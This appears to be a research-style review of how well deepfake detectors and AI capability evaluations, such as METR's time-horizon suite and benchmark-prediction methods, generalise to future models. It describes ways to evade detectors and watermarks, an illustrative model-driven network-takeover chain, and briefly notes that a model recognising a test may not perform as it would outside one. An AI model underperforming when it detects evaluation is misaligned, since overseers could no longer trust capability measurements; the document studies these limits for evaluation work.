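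This argument doesn't cover generators with a different decoder or none, such as DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels. Keeping the same decoder isn't always enough, as with Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo. The trace can also depend on the generator's training data. Xu and colleagues cite a face-generating latent diffusion model whose images had telltale frequency patterns. Those patterns could vanish when researchers trained the same architecture on LAION, a much broader dataset.

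Detectors of low-level traces have had very uneven results. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared several trained only on ProGAN images. NPR, which uses dependencies between neighbouring pixels, was right 95.1% of the time on one suite but 38.9% on SynthBuster. SAFE, which uses high frequencies, fell from 95.7% to 44.7% on the same two suites. Guessing would give about 50%, so differences in file format or image size, and not only the new generators, may have misled both detectors.

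A detector with a plausible mechanism may also succeed largely for other reasons. The detector DIRE passes an image through a diffusion model and back, on the theory that a generated image changes less than a photograph. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers later found that DIRE relied heavily on file format, because the photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were not.

A developer can check for this by changing the trace. If a detector relies on the ripple, filtering it out of a fake should make the detector miss that fake, and adding it to a photograph should cause a false alarm. If the detector passes both tests, that is probably better evidence of how it will perform on the next generator with that part than a few more held-out scores would be.

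Even a well-tested trace only covers generators that contain the component that leaves it. Suppose 70% of next year's generators keep a known decoder and the detector catches 95% of their images. If every generator counts equally, the developer can promise to catch about 67% of next year's fakes (0.70 × 95%). Tests can measure the 95%, but the 70% is a forecast of what companies will build, and outsiders can't check whether a closed product uses the decoder.

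### Traces that newer generators no longer leave

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue that several assumptions behind detection are weakening at once. The three researchers, who work at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, are mainly concerned with fake video and voice calls. The table combines their account with a Help Net Security news report on their work, *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*.

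| What detectors rely on | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| Visible seams where a fake face meets a real background | Diffusion models that generate the whole frame |
| Characteristic patterns in an image's frequencies | Combined systems that leave different patterns |
| Flicker and drifting faces between video frames | Video generators that keep frames consistent |
| Missing signs of life, such as natural blinks or a pulse | High-resolution generators that imitate them |
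| Traces that survive on their way to the viewer | Compression, screen capture and video-call software |

These weaknesses can add up. A clip may lack one trace because the generator is new and lose another during a video call.

Ho and colleagues didn't test any detectors for this argument, and the five assumptions are failing in different ways. When a generator makes the whole frame, there is no seam to find, so that trace is permanently lost. Frequency patterns have changed, but a retrained detector may be able to learn the new ones. That would fit Ding and colleagues' finding that even the 2019 detector of Wang and colleagues did far better on recent images once it was retrained on them. Compression was a problem for detectors long before the latest generators appeared. Ho and colleagues also say that a weakened assumption doesn't make a whole type of evidence useless.

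### Modelling photographs instead of fakes

A developer can also build a detector that learns only what photographs are like and flags anything that departs from them. The developer runs a large collection of photographs through a network that turns each one into a list of numbers, then records the average of each number and how the numbers vary together. A new image's score is its distance from the average, relative to that variation. The developer sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of a separate set of photographs lie beyond it. Because none of these steps uses generated images, the detector is no more tailored to existing generators than to future ones.

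Conformal prediction can guarantee that the threshold limits false alarms. If the next photograph is exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, it has at most a 1% chance of being flagged. The guarantee does not limit the share of fakes that pass. Developers train generators to produce images that resemble photographs, so a fake can be typical in everything the network measures.

The sampling problem also remains, because the developer now needs a fair sample of cameras. Xu and colleagues describe taking a photograph as a chain of processing steps, from amplifying the sensor's signal to producing the final image. Phone makers change these steps with new models and software updates. Many phones now merge several exposures and use neural networks to remove noise, so their photographs may differ from older ones in some of the same ways fakes do.

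When fakes are rare, even a small rise in the false alarm rate greatly reduces the share of alarms that are correct. Ho and colleagues give the example of a system that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, only 8.3% of its interventions are justified. A detector of fake images could have the same rates until a new phone comes to take a tenth of all photographs. If the detector flagged 30% of that phone's pictures, its overall false alarm rate would rise to 3.9%, and only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The 30% is hypothetical, but Lee and colleagues tested a detector trained on both real and fake images that flagged 70% of unfamiliar photographs.

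There are still reasons to prefer sampling cameras. A developer can buy a new phone, take pictures with it and know for certain that the pictures are real, and phone makers have no wish to set off the detector. Photographs may also be less varied than fakes. When Qin and colleagues went from one generator to eight, the spread of the fakes' features grew, while that of the photographs' features hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because all the photographs came from one collection, ImageNet. But the fakes were also more spread out in a larger set with varied photographs and thousands of generators.

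Someone can also evade a detector based on a model of real photographs by displaying a fake on a good screen and photographing it. The new photograph has a real camera's traces, so a detector that checks for them may not flag it.

### Large networks and thousands of generators

Many recent detectors don't depend on any trace their developers have identified. Some start from a large pretrained network such as CLIP, and others learn from as many generators as possible. Park and Owens used 4,803 in Community Forensics.

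Pretrained features help by limiting what a detector can learn. A network trained from scratch on one generator can memorise that generator's quirks. A linear formula applied to CLIP's output has much less freedom, so it is more likely to settle on a difference that several generators share. The developer may then need fewer generators, but because this advantage has little to do with how generators work, it gives no reason why the next one must show the same difference.

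Qin and colleagues found that the difference between real and generated images becomes less clear as generators are added. In CLIP's output, images from one generator clustered apart from real photographs, while images from thousands of generators overlapped with them. When they trained detectors on the same number of images from more and more generators, accuracy fell. So did the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between the real and fake averages with the spread within each group. A network trained in all its layers kept the groups further apart than one built on unchanged CLIP features.

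Park and Owens found that more generators helped until the benefit levelled off, whereas Qin and colleagues found that performance eventually declined. The two studies used different detectors, and a decline may mainly affect detectors that can't adapt their features. Qin and colleagues' detector, GAPL, adapts its features. It first learns a small set of typical patterns from three generators, ProGAN, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney, and then describes every image as a mixture of those patterns. In its developers' own test, GAPL averaged 90.4% accuracy over six suites, but it could still miss images from a new generator whose flaws aren't a mixture of the old ones.

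Training on thousands of generators therefore only enlarges the sample, so the limits on sampling still apply. To argue from mechanism instead, someone would have to identify what the detector responds to and explain why new generators can't avoid it. Success on other generators after training on just one is better evidence of a shared trace, as Xu and colleagues argue, because the detector had no chance to memorise the others. But FOX, which learned almost entirely from one generator and worked on many others, performed close to chance on FLUX.2 Klein.

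### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that a generator's maker adds to its output so that software can later recognise the output. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes one kind for language models. A secret rule uses each word to choose a "green list" for the next word, and the model favours words on that list. The detector applies the same rule and counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a human text of 200 words will contain about 100 green words, give or take seven, so one with 140 almost certainly came from the model. Image watermarks can work similarly, with a faint pattern across the pixels.

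A watermark can cover future generators whatever their architecture, because it doesn't depend on a flaw that the maker might fix. But the maker has to add it, and people who run an open generator on their own computers can often switch it off. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that an image is real.

Watermarks can also be removed or forged. Sadasivan and colleagues' detector caught 99.8% of watermarked passages at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. After another language model paraphrased the passages once, the detector caught 80.7%, and after five rounds it caught fewer than 20%. With a different paraphrasing model, it caught 54.6% after one round. The researchers also queried a watermarked model a million times to estimate its green lists for 181 common words, which let them write text that the detector mistook for the model's. These results are for text, and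 attacking an image watermark would require other methods.

Some companies instead use a standard called C2PA to attach a signed record of an image's origin to the file. Ho and colleagues point out that re-encoding the file or taking a screenshot can remove this record.

### How different fakes have to be

All these arguments depend on some difference between fakes and real items. Without a watermark, a generator could in principle become so good that hardly any difference remains. The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of real and generated items measures this difference, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.

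Because TV limits how much the probability of any event can differ, the share of fakes caught can't exceed the false alarm rate by more than TV. AUROC equals the average share of fakes caught as the false alarm rate goes from 0 to 1. Its highest possible value comes from letting the catch rate be the false alarm rate plus TV until it reaches 1, and then keeping it there. Adding up the area gives the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues proved for any detector:

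AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |

At that distance, even the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.875, misses about half of all fakes if it can wrongly flag only 1% of real items.

The theorem holds for images as well as text, but it doesn't determine how large the total variation (TV) is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models have a smaller TV, and they tested this in two ways. On artificial three-word sequences, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with web text like its training data, and found that TV fell as the models grew. To make that calculation possible, they merged the vocabulary into five groups. Merging words can lower TV but not raise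 it, so the true TV could be much larger. In images, a faint ripple that appears in every fake and no photograph would make TV equal to 1, however realistic the pictures looked.

A detector's accuracy also puts a lower limit on TV. If half the images are fake, TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. MAFDNet, which Ding and colleagues trained on their own suite of 26 recent generators, was right 88.5% of the time on that suite, so TV there is at least about 0.77. That figure includes any differences between the real and fake images that are unrelated to how they were made, although the researchers matched topics and file formats. Most of the 15 published detectors did little better than guessing on the same suite. The theoretical limit can't explain their failure, because the real and fake images differed enough for a detector to do much better.

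### Many items from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small TV needn't prevent detection if there are many items from the same source. Their example is a social media account whose posts are all written by a person or all by a machine. If the posts are independent, TV between a human series and a machine series rises towards 1 as the number of posts grows. By their calculation, the number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the per-post value, so halving it quadruples the number needed.

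If a feature appears in 55% of generated images and 45% of photographs, and the two do not otherwise differ, TV is 0.1. Looking for the feature in one image gives an AUROC of only 0.55. Counting it across 100 independent images from one account raises the AUROC to about 0.92, and 300 images raise it to about 0.99.

In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves and the second passage carried as much information as the first, the AUROC would rise only to about 0.81. Building the training set from pairs may also have helped.

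Pooling is useful for judging an account that posts only generated images, or a seller whose product photos all come from one generator. It doesn't help a newsroom with a single picture, and it works badly for an account that mixes real and fake images. Related items add less information, so Chakraborty and colleagues' formula requires more of them. A hundred pictures of the same scene, edited in the same app, may provide only as much information as a few unrelated pictures.

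The ideal detector in the proof cannot be built for an unreleased generator. It compares how probable the items are under the generator with how probable they are under human authorship, and nobody can know the generator's distribution before the generator exists. An existing detector can still average its scores over many images, but this helps only if it tends to give the new fakes higher scores than it gives photographs. If it tends to give them lower scores, averaging over more images makes a wrong answer more likely.

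### What human accuracy can tell us

*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das at Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. This could look like a sign that the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images is close to zero.

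But people are only one kind of detector, so their results can show that TV is at least a certain size but not that it is small. People can judge hands, lighting and lettering, but they can't see a faint ripple in the pixels. If the 54% counts only generated images, it doesn't give a lower limit either, because someone who calls every picture fake would spot 100% of the generated ones. We would also need to know how often people called a photograph fake.

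Human accuracy also depends on which pictures the researchers choose. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), a Microsoft study with over 12,500 participants and about 287,000 judgements, found a success rate of 62%. Participants did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes. TechSpot reports a 95% success rate for a detector that Microsoft was developing, though it may not have been tested on the same images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately used difficult pictures, and 165 people averaged 54% and improved little with repeated attempts.

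*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that images of faces from more recent generators weren't necessarily harder for people to recognise as AI-generated. Training helped, and training on a particular generator's flaws helped more than general training. So people, like software, do better when they know which generator they are dealing with, but training specific to a generator can't be developed until that generator has been released.

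Some people have stopped deepfake fraud without relying on the image or the voice. Help Net Security recounts an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive on a call, which failed when the target asked a personal question that only the real executive could answer. The question would have worked just as well against a newer generator, unless the impostor had known the answer.

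## Does a capability test still measure a model stronger than those it was built on?

A test of dangerous capabilities can apply to future models. If causing a certain harm requires a model to do some task, a model that can't do the task can't cause the harm. This reasoning depends on the harm, not on the model's design, so it should hold even for architectures that don't exist yet.

The argument supports reusing the test, but a developer still has to run it on each new model, because an older model's low score doesn't limit what a newer one can do. If the argument is sound, a low score is as reassuring for the new model as it was for the old one. A high score proves much less, because a model that can do one necessary task may still lack something else the harm requires.

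### When a failure is reassuring

Suppose testers want to rule out that a model could take over a corporate network without human help. The attack is a chain of steps, such as finding the machines on the network, getting into one of them and gaining an administrator's rights. A model that can't do one of these steps can't finish the chain. But there are usually several chains, and a model that can't find a flaw in the software might trick an employee into giving up a password instead. Testers therefore need to find a step that the model fails in every chain. They can check only the chains they have thought of, and a stronger model is more likely to find one they missed.

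People can also supply the missing step. If a criminal already has a stolen password and needs a model only for the rest of the attack, the model's failure to get in is irrelevant. Anyone making the claim therefore has to specify who is using the model and what that person can do without it.

The more obviously necessary a task is for an attack, the sooner models tend to pass it. Testers could choose a task that every attack requires, such as reading the output of a command, but every current model can do that, so the test would rule none of them out. AISI's 32-step simulated attack is far harder, but a model could fail it and still take over a real network with weaker defences.

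A failure also has to reflect the best the model can do with good tools, good prompts and enough time. Before the main test, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. It also checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Such choices can affect the result. When METR switched to new testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old one. The time horizon for o3 was 94 minutes under the old system and 78 under the new one. An attacker with months to improve the setup could presumably gain more.

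The model must also perform as it would outside the test, which is doubtful if it can recognise one.

Leaked answers cause the opposite error. A model that has trained on the solutions may pass a task it otherwise couldn't do. A leak can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, but it can't make the model's failures falsely reassuring. However, once the answers leak, a pass is no longer good evidence that the model has the capability. After Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on some of METR's public tasks, Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of them.

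The number of attempts also matters. A model that fails a task six times out of six could still have a true success rate as high as 39%, by the same calculation that gives the zero-failure bound for detectors. Even a 5% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying without anyone noticing, because at least one of a hundred independent attempts would almost certainly succeed.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

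Most suites combine many tasks of varying difficulty, and testers need a way to turn the results into a measure of ability. Item response theory, which researchers first developed for exams taken by people, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use a version in which a model's chance p of passing a task follows

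log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − slope × difficulty

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of passing. The slope, which is the same for every model, sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get harder. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This raises a 50% pass rate on a task to 73%, but a 98% pass rate only to 99.3%, a difference that would take hundreds of attempts to detect.

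Statisticians express this as the information that a task provides about ability, which is the square of the rate at which p changes with ability, divided by the variance of a single result. Under this formula the rate and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so the information does too.

| Chance of passing the task | Information, p(1 − p) | Tasks needed to match one passed half the time |
|---|---|---|
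| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 12.8 |

Tasks that a model nearly always fails are just as uninformative, so a suite can also be too hard. A suite measures a model well only if it has plenty of tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Builders can check this only with the models they have. For a much stronger model, most of the same tasks fall in the bottom row of the table and can no longer distinguish it from an even stronger one. If a model passes every task, raising its estimated ability always improves the fit, so there is no finite best estimate.

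### What METR's time horizon measures

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, which gives the scale a unit that people can understand. Professionals attempt most of the tasks under much the same conditions as the models, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then attempts each task about six to eight times. To the results, METR fits the curve

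p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so that 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. For the confidence interval, it repeats the fit on many resampled versions of the data, in which it redraws the families, then the tasks, then the attempts.

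A two-hour horizon means a model has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in human working time, and models usually finish several times faster. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would often need less time.

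The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 models, assuming nothing about how the two are related except that longer tasks are never easier. They found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The data don't show whether the relation changes again beyond the longest tasks tested.

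### Where the suite runs out

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new suite narrowed the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, which was the longest at the time, from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours.

The next Claude model erased most of that gain within weeks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks a model passes and tasks it fails to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 had solved some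 of the hardest tasks in the suite.

The curve shows why the interval is so wide. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is roughly what METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, a model passes one-minute tasks 98% of the time and one-hour tasks 82% of the time. It still passes 30-hour tasks 37% of the time, and the suite has no longer tasks. If β were known and the tasks were independent, a hundred tasks that the model passed half the time would determine its horizon to within a factor of about 1.9 either way, while a hundred tasks that it passed 98% of the time would determine it only to within a factor of about 10.

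Near the end of the scale, the estimate can also depend on results that should hardly matter, such as Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very short tasks. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so its predicted success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Other reasonable curves gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

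METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

The upper ends of the two intervals, 55 and 66 hours, are well beyond the longest task and come from extending a curve into a range where no model has attempted anything. The models may still differ in capability even though their intervals overlap almost completely, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and both models faced the same ones.

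The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26. It found that four-fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest times in a noisy list are more likely to be too high than too low, and one rough correction for this would cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30%. But METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that many people fail can look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. These corrections have opposite effects, and nobody knows how they would combine.

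### Ruled out or merely not ruled out

Suppose a developer decides that a model with a horizon above 40 hours needs extra security. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 12 hours, so the developer could rule out a horizon that long, at least for work like METR's tasks. It couldn't do so for Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon could still have been well below 40 hours, but the result would have been the same, "not ruled out", for a model with a horizon of a thousand hours.

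Developers who justify a release with low scores need an upper limit on the model's ability, which a saturated suite can no longer provide. They must then assume the model is capable, find another kind of evidence, or predict how it would score on harder tasks.

While the old suite still had tasks hard enough to test the strongest models, the upper limits on its estimates seem to have been right. METR lists estimates from both the old suite and the enlarged one for seven models, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and each new estimate is below the old suite's upper limit for that model. This is a weak check because 155 of the enlarged suite's 228 tasks came from the old one, some with changes.

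### Can tests still set an upper limit?

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but having three people attempt each of 30 forty-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled work even if everyone succeeded, or about two years for one full-time employee. Stronger models may appear before the results are in. Long tasks may also be less like real work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, while projects that take people weeks usually involve colleagues and unclear goals.

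Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview exhausted METR's suite only at a 50% success rate, a standard he considers arbitrary. He says the suite has plenty of room left at 80% success, and more at 95%. The figures for Opus 4.6 support him on the 80% rate, since its horizon there was only a little over an hour. But according to METR, measuring a horizon at 99% would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

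Marcus's argument works better for some purposes than others. A company that wants a model to maintain its software needs reliability, so a test at an 80% or 95% success rate still sets a useful upper limit on what it can delegate. For misuse, a lower success rate may be enough, because an attacker who can easily retry and recognise a success needs only one. If a model succeeds on a fifth of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Retrying helps less when a model fails some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of those near its horizon. But to rule out misuse, testers need tasks at which the model almost never succeeds, and METR's suite has few of those for Mythos Preview.

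A model's record in real work might also provide upper limits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate was 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. With the values used above for Opus 4.6, METR's curve predicts about 70% success on three-hour tasks, so a long horizon on METR's suite doesn't mean similar success on all research work.

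That is good evidence against reading "not ruled out" as "capable", but it sets an upper limit only for the kind of work OpenAI measured. A cyberattack may be closer to METR's tasks than to a research job, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether it worked, so a model that fails at half of its ordinary assignments could still be a very capable hacker.

METR has since moved to harder and less tidy tests. In its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A speed contest has no fixed top score, so a stronger model can keep improving its result for much longer than on a pass-or-fail task. But the tester still has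 to decide what speed would be worrying.

METR's latest update, from 20 November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and found to be of no use. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

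Because of these failures, METR can measure again, but perhaps not for long. Newsroom America adds that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The link to harm is also weaker than in the network example. A model that designs poor evaluations might still speed up AI research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose the direction. METR would have to show that the research it worries about requires this kind of judgement, or that people couldn't supply it fast enough.

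## Can the scores of today's models predict those of the next?

A tester who can't build harder tasks quickly enough might try to predict how a new model would do on them. Researchers have based such predictions on the model's answers to a few questions, its scores on other benchmarks, the text of its solutions, and the computing power used to train it. Only predictions based on computing power can be made before the model exists. The other methods need access to the new model, and they use older models to learn how results on a small or easy test relate to results on a larger or harder one.

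### Predicting a full score from 50 questions

Running a whole benchmark can be slow and expensive. The simplest shortcut is to give the model a random sample of the questions and report the share it gets right. With 50 questions and a true score of 70%, this share has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

Benchmark prediction tries to reduce that error by using results from older models that have answered every question. If the older models that solved question 17 usually did well overall, while success on question 30 had little to do with the total, question 17 should count for more. A regression can learn a weight for each sampled question from these results, then predict the new model's full score from its 50 answers.

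In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a model's benchmark score from a small share of the questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They first fitted the methods to a random three-quarters of the models and treated the rest as new. The plain average of 50 random questions missed the true score by 4.8 points on average. A regression on 50 random questions missed by 2.9 points, and searching 10,000 random samples for the best set of questions lowered this only to 2.7. Earlier methods that choose their questions more cleverly did no better than the regression on random questions.

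In a second test, the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The plain average missed by 4.6 points, about the same as before, because it doesn't use older models. The simple regression missed by 13.6 points and the version with the search by 12.8. Increasing the number of questions to 200 reduced the plain average's error to 2.0 points, but both regressions still missed by 11.1.

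The second test is closer to real use, since a developer's new flagship model usually beats the earlier ones. But it sorts models by score, not by release date, so it isn't a forward test.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, offer a likely explanation for the failure. Their own regression tended to predict scores that were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, because regression commonly pulls predictions towards the average of the models it was fitted to. A much stronger model may also answer every sampled question correctly, and a formula fitted to weak models has no example of the total score that goes with a perfect sample.

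### A correction that tolerates stronger models

Only one of the 11 methods beat the plain average on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a statistical technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts from the plain average and uses the older models only to correct for an unusually hard or easy sample of questions. For a benchmark of N questions, of which the new model answers n, the formula is

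estimate = score on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (predicted score on the other questions − predicted score on the sample)

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the new model gets 60% of a random 50 right. The tester fits a regression on those 50 questions that uses older models' results on a question to predict whether the new model solves it. If the regression predicts an average of 62% on the 50 sampled questions and 68% on the other 950, the sample was probably about six points harder than the rest. Since the other 950 questions are 95% of the benchmark, the estimate for the full benchmark is 60 + 0.95 × 6, or 65.7%.

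The correction depends only on the difference between the two average predictions. If the regression's predictions for the new model are 20 points too low on every question, both averages are 20 points too low and the estimate stays the same. If the older models' results don't help predict the new model's, and the regression predicts the same chance of success on every question, the correction is zero and the estimate is the plain average.

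On the strongest 30% of models, this method missed by 4.0 points instead of 4.6, and it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. This modest gain almost disappeared with 200 questions. It also depended on how closely the new model resembled the older ones. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the corrected average of 50 items was more accurate overall than the plain average of 100, but less accurate for the models whose successes and failures were least like those of the older models.

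Bowyer and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven benchmarks, using 30 older models and a tenth of the questions. The table shows the root-mean-square error in points, which gives extra weight to large errors. In the last two rows, the methods always predict the scores of the strongest 30% of models.

| Older models used | Best regression | Plain average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
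| Same range of ability as the new ones | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Sampled from the weakest 70% | 8.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Sampled from the weakest 50% | 11.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The middle row is the most informative. Its older models came from everything below the top 30%, so no gap in ability separated the two groups, yet the regression's error still more than quadrupled. The regression also became worse at ranking models, putting about 8% of pairs in the wrong order when the older models covered the same range of ability and about 24% when they came from the weakest half. The plain average got about 12% wrong in the latter case. The replication isn't fully independent, because it uses leaderboard results that Zhang and colleagues had processed, but the best regression is a new one and failed in the same way.

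### Can two numbers describe a model?

A tester might also predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. This could work if a few underlying abilities determine most scores, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) argued from about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used a small set of such abilities, estimated from simpler benchmarks that involve no actions, to predict how well GPT-4 would perform on agent tasks, where a model takes actions over several steps.

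*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiles public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Developers and outside testers had published only 23.3% of the possible scores. The paper finds that two factors describe the scores well. With one factor, each AI model has a number for its ability, and each benchmark has a number for how strongly it depends on that ability. Multiplying the two gives the predicted score, relative to the benchmark's average. A second factor adds another such product.

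The first factor is close to general ability, and scores on every benchmark rise with it. The second separates coding and long-document tasks from web search and competition mathematics.

According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, two factors explain more than 90% of the variation between models. That figure comes from small parts of the score table with no missing scores, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on 13. Two factors always explain much of the variation in tables this small. The scores of six models, measured from their average, can vary in at most five independent directions, so the two largest would account for at least 40% of the variation even if the scores were random. In the six-model table they account for 96%, far above that minimum, but this result covers only models that have scores on all 13 benchmarks.

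Hiding known scores and predicting them is a better check. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, two factors predicted them more accurately than one or several. Their final method, BenchPress, also accounts for each model's average level. Its median error was 4.6 points, but a few predictions missed by much more. This accuracy is often good enough for deciding which benchmarks to run, but someone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs to know about the large misses.

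### Predicting models outside the table

The half-hidden test leaves some of every model's scores in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a forward test on 27 models. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the others. The median error for a typical model was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

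The last two figures understate the method's error because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 real ones. Revealing one score has little effect on the median, so the 9.2-point figure is probably the fairest guide to how well the method predicts a model that has had little testing.

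Zeng and Papailiopoulos split their 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third from each of the others. Predictions from the middle third were more accurate than those from the oldest. Predictions also got worse when they removed the models whose scores most resembled the new model's, and they concede that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model's scores without such a close match. They describe both effects as properties of the present table that future releases may not share.

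The language model GPT-5.5 predicted scores more accurately than BenchPress, but its advantage may not hold for new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a hidden score. Its median error was 3.5 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it couldn't. Some of the advantage may come from published scores that GPT-5.5 had memorised, and it can't have memorised the scores of a model released after its training.

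### Forecasts from computing power

Language models learn by predicting text, and a model's loss measures how little probability the model assigns to the words that actually come next. Loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. Developers know roughly how much computing power a planned training run will use, so they can often forecast the new model's loss from the losses of smaller models. Forecasts of specific abilities have been much less reliable.

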